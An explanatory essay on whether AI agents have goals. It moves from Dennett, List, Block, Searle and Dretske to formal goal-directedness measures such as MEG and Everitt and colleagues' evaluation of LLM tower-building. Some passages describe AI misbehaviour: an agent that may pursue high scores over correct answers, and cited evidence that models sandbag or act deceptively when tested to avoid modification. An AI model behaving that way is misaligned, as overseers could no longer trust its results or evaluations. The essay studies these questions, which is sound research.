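Dennett used the Game of Life to show how a system made of simple parts can be explained by beliefs and goals. The game is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. Small groups of cells called gliders travel across the grid, and from gliders and similar parts one could in principle build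 a universal computer of about 10¹³ cells and program it to play chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next output by looking for a good move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. This method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. It is also imprecise, and Dennett remarks that in ordinary chess it can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves.

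A language model is like the Game of Life in that its developers have every parameter and could, given enough time, calculate each next token by hand. But it is much quicker to say that the agent needs a waiting time, has found one page closed and will probably try another.

Dennett argues that we would have beliefs even if physics alone could predict our behaviour. In a passage from *True Believers*, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones days in advance from the motions of particles, without any notion of brokers or bids. He says they would still be missing something if they did not also see us as intentional systems. Going by the 1991 definition, they would be missing a short description of our behaviour that is true of us even if they don't need to use it.

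The same definition allows two real patterns in one set of behaviour. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour far better than chance and treat their failures as noise, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argues that even if she does, this need not show that Brown's interpretation was the true one, since Jones may have predicted other choices better, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. There may be no deeper fact about which beliefs she really had.

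The training history did not settle whether the planner's agent aims at correct figures or at answers that would score well. Two observers who disagreed about this would make the same predictions for nearly every task. They would differ only where the scorer makes mistakes, and those cases matter most to someone who relies on the agent. An engineer could look inside the network for an answer, but on Dennett's account she would then be taking the design stance rather than the intentional stance.

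### Agency as the best explanation

Many philosophers can't accept that being an agent is just being predictable in a certain way. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats agency as a real capacity of the system. If we need the intentional stance to explain what a system does, that is evidence that it has this capacity. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that the holder can drive but isn't what being able to drive consists in. Physicists likewise take how much gravity explains as evidence that it exists.

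Successful predictions may be reasonable evidence that a system has some goal-like organisation, but Dennett's concession about mechanisms implies that they need not show what that organisation is.

List's larger subject is free will, which he thinks requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Explaining something as a choice presupposes options. He argues that a system can have them even if its program is deterministic, because describing it as an agent leaves out most of the exact state of the machine, and what remains is compatible with more than one next step. Causal control requires the system's goals and beliefs to make a difference to what it does. A mental state is a "difference-making cause" of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

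1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote that way, he would have kept his arm down, and with the same intention at a similar meeting he would have raised it. The exact state of his neurons is a poorer explanation. If one neuron had fired a moment later, he would still have voted "yes", so it is false that he would have kept his arm down without that exact state.

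We can try the same test on the planner's agent. For the first counterfactual, we give it another task, such as summarising the closed page, and see whether it still goes to the file server. For the second, we keep the task but change the region, the year or the design of the website. If the detour disappears when the task changes but remains after the other changes, the goal looks like a difference-making cause. However, we changed the task by changing the instructions, and we are only assuming that this also changed a goal inside the system. A sceptic could say that the words triggered the detour directly. To rule that out, researchers would have to find the state in the network that is supposed to be the goal and alter it without changing the text.

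### Thermostats and chess programs

Critics often complain that the intentional stance applies to far too much, and Dennett's own examples invite this complaint. In *True Believers* he writes that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, and that a clam keeps its shell closed until something convinces it that the danger has passed. He also cites an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths.

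List's counterfactuals don't exclude the thermostat. Suppose the dial is at 20 and the heating comes on in a room at 17°C. The heating would have stayed off if the dial had been at 15, and with the dial at 20 it would also have come on in other rooms that were equally cold. So the dial setting is a difference-making cause of the heating. List instead excludes the thermostat because nobody needs the words "believes" and "wants" to explain it. An account of a sensor and a switch is simpler and covers everything it does. In the terms of *Real Patterns*, the intentional description saves hardly any bits.

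The chess computer is a harder case, and List and Dennett disagree about it. List points out that one can describe it as a function that takes each position to a definite next position, with no mention of choice, and he concludes that calling it a choice-making agent would be an over-interpretation. But stating that function without saying what the program maximises would mean giving its reply in every position, and there are far too many positions to do that. List allows in a footnote that if the function can't be stated without the program's objective, one might argue that the description still includes choice. Dennett's view seems stronger for an opponent who has to predict the next move.

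Complexity is not enough to justify explaining a system by beliefs and goals either; the explanation also has to work. List would be willing to treat an AI system as a choice-making agent if it were so complex that other explanations became infeasible in practice. But a hurricane's path is also hard to calculate, and attributing goals to the hurricane doesn't help forecasters predict it.

### The machine that looks everything up

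Ned Block's objection, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour and yet differ in intelligence because of how they process information. He imagined a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but only because its programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone could type in a conversation of limited length. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply next to it. Block concluded that it has no intelligence.

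Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation had 1,000 words and only two sensible choices for each, the table would have to cover about 10³⁰¹ conversations, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block only needs it to be possible in principle. By the standard of *True Believers*, the machine is a believer, since ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its replies as well as it predicts a person's. (John Searle's objection, that following rules for symbols is not understanding them, is about where meaning comes from.)

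Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks we learn this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. It says only what its programmers have told it to say, like a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else whispers to him. This may not avoid Block's conclusion. A woman who can't hear the whispering hears the same poem from him as from a suitor who composed it himself, so the difference between the two suitors is how their words came about.

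List can avoid this problem more easily, since he treats the success of the stance only as evidence, and evidence can mislead. His causal test also helps somewhat. Changing a person's goals changes thousands of things she would say, whereas changing one entry in the table changes only one reply, so nothing in the table functions as a goal.

Block's machine is also a poor analogy for a language model. A network with billions of parameters can't store 10³⁰¹ conversations, so if it responds sensibly in a large share of them, it must use something much more compact than a table. This is a reason to expect general structure inside the network, though that structure need not consist of beliefs and goals.

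### Answers that change with the wording

Unlike Block's machine, language models may contradict themselves when a different user asks the same question or the same user rewords it. List discusses the objection that such outputs can't reflect stable inner states and that the model is only a "stochastic parrot" whose outputs fit its inputs statistically.

Inconsistency matters to Dennett too, because the intentional stance begins by assuming that the system is rational. When a system isn't fully rational, the observer can adjust her account of it. For example, if a creature draws a certain kind of inference about food but not about danger, she can assume it follows separate rules for the two subjects. But each adjustment makes prediction more cumbersome, and Dennett says that after enough of them she has dropped the assumption of rationality and is predicting from the design stance.

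Suppose an agent stops at access notices in 90 trials out of 100. If the ten failures all involved notices in Greek, we could say that the agent didn't understand those notices. But if the failures depended on whether the notice ended in a full stop, beliefs and goals would not help explain them, and we would have to find out how the network processes punctuation. People usually respond more to meaning than to such details. Dennett observes that a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and that its typography matters much less than what passers-by take it to mean.

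Levinstein and Herrmann, in a 2025 article that List quotes, reply that training a model to predict text might itself give it beliefs. Accurate beliefs about the world help a person work out how to get from Prague to Toronto, and they might also help a network predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it "largely an empirical matter" whether language models have beliefs. List adds that Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models represent space and time, and that these representations held up when the prompts varied.

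*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a more direct test, in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found an internal representation of the state of the board, and when they altered it, the model's behaviour changed. This is close to the intervention needed to test List's counterfactuals. But the altered representation resembles a belief about the board, and a similar result for a goal would be more relevant here. The review also warns that researchers can sometimes decode information that a network does not use.

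Some of the inconsistency may come from treating several believers as one. The review mentions a proposal to understand a language model as "a superposition of perspectives". If the believer is the temporary combination at work in one conversation, rather than the network that all users share, then opposite answers in two conversations are no more a contradiction than opposite answers from two people. On this view, the system's beliefs and goals may last only as long as the conversation. Contradictions within one conversation would still count as inconsistency, and the review notes that accuracy can decline over long exchanges.

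### How readily people see purpose

People readily adopt the intentional stance, even toward moving shapes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants an animation of geometric figures, including triangles and a circle, moving about. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the participants described a social scene of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Later experiments found that even simple patterns of motion can give an impression of life and purpose. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its replies.

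How people interpret a machine's behavior also depends on their beliefs and culture. The review reports that Spatola and colleagues showed participants examples of people interacting with robots and asked how plausible they found mental, human or spiritual interpretations. Stronger animistic beliefs, such as the belief that things have spirits, made East Asian participants more willing to ascribe thought to the robots but not emotion, and Western participants more willing to ascribe emotion but not thought. The review also cites evidence that many chatbot users ascribe some felt experience to language models, and that more frequent users do so more. Frequent users might have learned something about the models, or they might just have got into the habit of seeing them this way.

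Justin Barrett, who studies the origins of religion, explains the tendency by comparing the harm from different mistakes. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit by fleeing from a bush that only the wind has moved, and 100 units by ignoring a predator. On average, it does better to flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 in 101, even though it may then be wrong nearly every time it runs.

An impression of purpose is weak evidence that a system has goals. Suppose that 95 per cent of fluent systems with goals give observers this impression, and so do 90 per cent of those without. The impression then multiplies the odds that a system has goals by 95/90, or about 1.06. A track record of predicting a system's behaviour from its supposed goals is much better evidence, provided that observers commit to their predictions in advance and do better than they would with a simpler account of the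 system. Dennett draws the same contrast with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events, but he says that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever think that language models already do better than ELIZA in this respect, because the impression of agency soon disappears in conversation with ELIZA but survives with language models. The review objects that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Conversation is also a poor test because these models learned from text written by people who had goals. A person in the agent's place might write "I still need the figure for last year", so someone who knew about people could predict that sentence without knowing anything about the agent's own goals. A more informative test would be to predict what the agent does over many steps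 in a setting unlike those in its training, such as whether it keeps looking for the waiting time after a tool has failed in an unfamiliar way.

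## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Predicting a system's behaviour from its supposed goals is evidence that the system is goal-directed only if the predictions are better than those of a simpler account. To apply this test, a researcher has to choose the simpler account and a way to score the two. Since 2018 several groups of computer scientists, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, have proposed formulas for this comparison. The formulas give definite numbers in small artificial worlds, but only after the researcher has made many decisions.

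### A goal-seeker or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stance into a contest between two models of the same behaviour. One treats the system as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which picks whichever outputs best serve some goal. Let *x* be the inputs that the system has received and *y* the outputs it has given. Let *M*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the mechanical model gives to those outputs, and *G*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the goal-seeking model gives to them. If an observer starts out thinking that the two kinds of system are equally likely, Bayes' rule says that

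P(agent | x, y) = G(y | x) / [G(y | x) + M(y | x)].

For example, if the goal-seeking model *G* gave the observed outputs a probability of 0.03 and the mechanical model *M* gave them 0.01, the probability that the system is an agent would be 0.75. *M* averages over possible devices, and *G* averages over a list of candidate goals and over how often the system makes mistakes in pursuing them.

The researchers tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device model, the triangle reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, and there are about 280 trillion (4²⁴) ways to assign a next move to all of them. In the agent model, the triangle tries to reach one of the balloons. The table below shows the results for six paths. "Surprise" is minus the natural logarithm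 of the probability a model gave to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | under 1 in 10 million |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | under 1 in 10 million |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | over 99.99% |
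| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | over 99.99% |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The method still classified it as an agent, because this balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions were unlikely to lead there. It classified the path with a change of target as an agent only because the researchers used a version of the goal-seeking model that allows a system to switch goals. Under the version without switching, the path's surprise was 92.1, and it would have been classified as a device.

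The random path shows that the method can give a high probability to a description that predicts badly. Assigning equal probability to each of the four possible moves at all 100 steps would have produced a surprise of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than either model's. But the formula has to divide all the probability between the two models, so it gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device.

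The list of candidate goals matters too. Avoiding walls was not on the list, so the triangle that follows walls could not be assigned that goal, though an observer might be tempted to say it wants to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues remark that the temptation fades once somebody states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They regard the thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A network trained to choose moves in the board game Go is easier to describe by its goal, even if it never looks ahead, because "it wants to win" is short and describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers.

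To avoid choosing the lists by hand, one could in theory include every device and every goal that a computer program can express, and give each a starting weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is the length of its program in bits. But any goal-seeker can be rewritten as a device by adding a program of fixed length that works out what the goal requires. The length of that program therefore limits how strongly the evidence can favour agency, no matter how long anyone watches. Taking computing time into account weakens this limit, but could make nearly everything look like an agent, because the time the agent model spends on planning is not counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving goals a lower weight, such as 2⁻²ˡ. That may be sensible, but the observed behaviour does not determine how large the correction should be.

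### Changing what actions do

A record of behaviour can also make luck look like purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

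In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and sets off left or right across ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it sets off to the left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter changes the ice so that *p* = 0.25. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start setting off to the left once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do just as well as a real one before the change, but it would not adapt.

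The same method can separate ends from means. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice and in where the cheese is. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to care about the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions, which are goals and which are neither.

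Oddly, under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent on its own but is one when considered together with the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy no longer adapts once training has ended. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

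Language-model agents don't fit neatly into this division. Their parameters are usually fixed while they work, but they can be told about a change in plain words, as people can. Suppose the hospital planner's instructions had included a warning that the ministry's file server now holds only invented practice data. An agent seeking the correct figure should then ignore the server. If it did, the network itself would not have changed, but the network and text together would have adapted.

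The definition can also expose influence that nobody intended. An earlier paper led by Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, proposed a way to stop content recommenders from pushing people towards extreme views. The recommender would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks, so it would supposedly have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that engineers commonly build such a model from records of past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The recommender would be adapting to its own effect on people's opinions, which counts as goal-directed influence under the definition.

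To apply the test, an experimenter has to choose the variables, know how to measure and alter each one, and be able to alter the rules that connect them in a way that the system can find out about. The proof that the procedure gives the right answer assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. Even in theory, the procedure makes some mistakes, such as labelling a person and a robot as one agent when they work together and share a single objective.

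### Counting the evidence in bits

*Discovering Agents* classifies a system as an agent or not. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree and returned to asking how well a goal predicts behaviour. They called their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is how random a policy's choices are.

The calculation starts with a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. For every level of success between the worst and the best possible, one finds the policy that reaches this level on average and is otherwise as random as it can be. The result is a family of imaginary pursuers of *U*, from hopeless to perfect, with no other habits. One then picks the member that best predicts the real system and checks how much better it does than blind guessing:

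MEG(π, U) = max E [ Σ ( log π*(D | I) − log(1/n) ) ].

In this formula, π is the real system's policy, *D* is a decision, *I* is the information available when the system makes it, and *n* is the number of options. The symbol π* is a member of the imaginary family, and "max" means we use the member that predicts best. The sum Σ runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the real system does.

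Suppose a system has to choose between two links, one of which leads to the figure it was asked for. Let the useful link be worth +1 and the other −1. For a single decision, the members of the family choose the useful link with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β says how strongly a member favours the better option. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. If the real system picks the useful link with probability 0.8, the best-predicting member has β = ln 2, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, its score is

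0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ ≈ −0.26 − 0.46 + 1 = 0.28 bits.

A system that always picks the useful link scores 1 bit, and one that picks it half the time scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues work through the same case with a mouse that heads for cheese with probability 0.8. They use natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.69 instead of 1, and the mouse scores 0.19.

The bits measure evidence for a goal-seeking policy over a random one. Ten perfect choices in a row give 10 bits, or odds of 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1. Long tasks can therefore produce higher scores than short ones, so comparing raw scores across tasks of different sizes would be misleading. The score also depends on how the system responds to its situation. If the useful link is on the left half the time, a system that always picks the left link is right half the time and scores 0, even though its behaviour is completely regular.

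A system that always picks the *useless* link also scores 1 bit. This makes some sense, because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but few people would say the system was directed towards the figure. MacDermott and colleagues mention that any system that does worse than chance could get a negative score.

If a system's goal is unknown, one can calculate the score for every utility function in a class and take the highest. The researchers compared this method with scoring a known goal in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where the task is to cross from one corner to another without being blown off a cliff. They widened the target from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. As the task gets easier, more policies do well at it, so success is weaker evidence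 that a system is pursuing the goal. But the highest score over the class stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares, and a goal that included only those squares predicted its behavior better than the official goal did.

Unlike the experiments with the mouse on the ice, MEG can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system must score at least as high on goal-directedness towards the step as towards the outcome. If the waiting time depended only on the spreadsheet, an agent whose goal concerned the waiting time would score at least as high for the spreadsheet.

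### Choosing what to measure

Anything that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed towards some goal. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, we can write a utility function that awards 1 for exactly those replies and 0 for anything else, and the model will maximise it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. They instead measure goals only over chosen variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as which squares it reaches on a grid. Another solution is to penalise complicated utility functions.

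The researcher then has to choose the variables, and a bad choice can hide a goal. If the planner's agent sought her approval and we recorded only whether each figure was correct, the agent might score low whenever a wrong but pleasing answer was available. A low score therefore only means that these variables contain little evidence of a goal. Similarly, if someone leaves the cheese out of the description of the mouse's world, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* will treat the mouse's position as its final goal.

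MEG also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in one early move can get very different scores because that move leads them into different situations. For the planner's agent, this means that the goals "find correct figures" and "earn high scores" get the same MEG score if the scorer makes no mistakes in the situations sampled. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour after deliberately changing the environment might distinguish real goals from goals that merely fit the same behaviour, but they leave that for later work.

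The three definitions give different results for the thermostat because they measure different things. Orseau and colleagues compare the lengths of descriptions, which makes it a borderline case. Kenton and colleagues test whether the system would adapt to a new heater, and by that test the thermostat is not an agent unless we include its designers. MEG measures how well the goal predicts the system's choices. If either "on" or "off" is clearly better at each minute for keeping the room at 20°C, and the thermostat always picks the better one, it scores one bit a minute, the highest score possible for a system with two options.

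*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this kind of relativity is unavoidable. It starts from Barandiaran's definition of agency, which requires a system to have several properties at once, and concludes that whether a thermostat has agency depends on the chosen reference frame. It predicts that the conclusion will hold under other definitions of agency. Speed in physics also depends on a reference frame. A passenger walking along a train has one speed measured from the train and another measured from the platform, but the speed is a matter of fact once we choose the frame. Likewise, a system's MEG score is a matter of fact once we fix the variables and the system's boundary. The analogy is limited, because physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, but there is no general rule for converting a verdict on the thermostat alone into a verdict on the thermostat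 with its designers.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It criticises MEG on conceptual and technical grounds, and finds that researchers who try to detect goals inside a network struggle to define what would count as one. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents instead. The criticism is strong against attempts to give a single number for how much purpose a system has, but weaker against using the measures to compare agents. If two agents face the same choices and we score both on the same variables, we can learn which agent's behaviour a given goal predicts better, even if someone with other interests would have picked other variables.

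### Ability and effort

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might not be very interested in cheese. MEG gives it 0.28 bits in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

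GD = (R − R₀) / (R꜀ − R₀).

Here *R* is the model's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the average score from acting at random, and *R*꜀ is the best average score possible with the model's abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities has a GD of 1, even if it does the task badly.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the available blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower averaging 15 cm, and the tallest two out of four make one averaging 17 cm. Suppose a model can judge heights well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. Its GD is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A less able model that could average only 16.2 cm, and did so, would have a GD of 1.

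The model could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For a block of 8 cm, a single reading would typically be wrong by about 0.8 cm, and the average of four readings by about 0.4 cm. The researchers tested how accurately a model could estimate heights in a separate task that involved only one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations gave *R*꜀.

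Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks. In the first, the model was given the height of each block and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, in an environment that replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The third combined all the tasks, so the model had to measure, plan and build. For each task, the researchers separately tested the component skills, such as listing possible arrangements or building a specified one.

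They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times each with three, four and five blocks. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the oldest were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The results therefore cover a generation of models without that kind of reasoning and may not hold for later ones.

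Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they may have fallen slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

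The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also asked them to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, to see whether they would start again. Apart from the Gemini models, those that persisted more also scored higher on the other tasks. Everitt and colleagues take the consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at building the tallest tower when told to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what it was capable of.

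A less interesting explanation would be that models get worse as the text they are working with gets longer. The researchers checked this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause. Poor planning is harder to rule out. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always seemed to understand what steps a task needed, but on three tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

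The test also covers only the goal the researchers gave the model. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and taking twenty readings of a block conflicts with both. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who weigh any task against saving energy. A low score could therefore come from a competing goal instead of a general lack of drive. If we scored the planner's agent only on finding the waiting time, it would get a lower GD for stopping at the ministry's notice, which it was able to get round, than for carrying on. The researchers say that many ethical principles depend on goal-directedness being partial, since it is fine to make money but not by fraud.

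Finally, the method estimates ability from performance, so it assumes that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. A model that was equally careless at both would seem to have little ability and get a high GD. Deliberate underperformance would distort the result in the same way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes underperform or behave deceptively when tested, arguably to avoid being modified. It warns that as systems become more capable, doing well at a task becomes weaker evidence of their goals, because a system with quite different goals may find it useful to be helpful. It therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

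## What a machine's goals are about

A goal is always about something in particular. If the planner's agent has a goal, something must make it about waits for hip operations rather than spreadsheets, high scores or the next line of text. A person can want shorter waiting lists because she can think about waiting lists. Behavioural measures don't explain what makes a machine's goal about one thing rather than another, since researchers write down the candidate goals themselves and check which one fits. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anything inside a computer is about the world in its own right, or only because people interpret it that way, as they do the ink on a road sign.

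### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a machine's goals aren't about anything comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never says so. Some researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories. Searle tested the claim by imagining himself doing the program's work.

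Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him a script, a story and questions, all in Chinese, along with a program, which is a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that he is answering questions about a story. When the stories are in English, he understands them. A computer running the program does only what he did with the Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

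Searle later put the argument in three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and formal operations alone are not enough for contents. The room is meant to support the third premise. The philosopher David Chalmers answered with a parody: recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form alone is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Unlike a program on a shelf, a running program is a physical process, and its causes and effects might give its states content. Searle thought that only the right causal powers could produce content, and that brains have them but programs don't. He pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But he didn't think a mind had to be made of neurons. He thought Martians might have minds with a different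 chemistry, and regarded that as a question for experiment.

Searle held that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. On his view, computers have only derived intentionality and lack the original kind, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The agent's output would then be about hips only because the planner reads it that way, and any goal we find in the agent would really be the planner's or the developers'.

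Dennett rejected the contrast between original and derived intentionality. He held that all intentionality is derived, because even when we ascribe beliefs to each other we are using a method of prediction. If he is right, people have no kind of intentionality that machines lack. But an observer who interprets a machine has thoughts about it, and Dennett's critics can ask where those thoughts get their content.

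### The system and the robot

Many of Searle's opponents conceded that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but said that the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle added that if input, output and some processing in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

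Searle's answer about memorising is less decisive than it looks. The philosopher David Cole points out that if people outside asked in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies would not describe Searle, whose memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If a mind produced the replies, it would be a different mind from his, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that no such mind exists. Searle is right, though, that this gives no positive reason to think anything in the room understands.

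According to the robot reply, a computer's symbols would be connected to real hamburgers if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He also noted that the reply is inconsistent with the original claim that manipulating symbols is enough. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended computational theories of the mind, answered that a man in the robot's head is obviously the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but that this doesn't make every link wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

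The planner's agent has some connection to the world, since its requests reach a real server and the replies depend on what is stored there. Searle would say the refusal notice was just more squiggles. To settle the matter, we need a theory of which connections make a state about something.

### Dretske: an indicator with a job

A theory of what a state represents has to allow for error, because a state that can't be wrong doesn't really represent anything. The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If her "cat" state represented whatever caused it, it would represent cats or crumpled paper, and she would have made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

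Fred Dretske began with signs that can't be wrong. On his definition, a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, given certain background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1.

A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. In one of Dretske's examples, squirrels ring them too, because people have started making doorbells out of nuts. If squirrels caused one ring in twenty, the probability that a ring was caused by a visitor would fall to 0.95, and the bell would no longer indicate a visitor. But it could still have the function of indicating visitors, since a thing can fail to perform its function. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

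He thought that learning could supply the function. Suppose a state inside an animal indicates nearby food, and moving towards the food is rewarded. Conditioning then strengthens the link between the state and the movement because of what the state indicates. The state has been recruited as a cause of that movement, and it now represents food. If something other than food later triggers the state, the animal is in error.

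Suppose that during training, some pattern of activity in the network occurs only when a page is closed, and that the agent scores better if it tries another address after this pattern. Training will strengthen the link between the pattern and trying another address. By Dretske's account, the pattern then represents a closed page, and the agent can wrongly represent an open page as closed.

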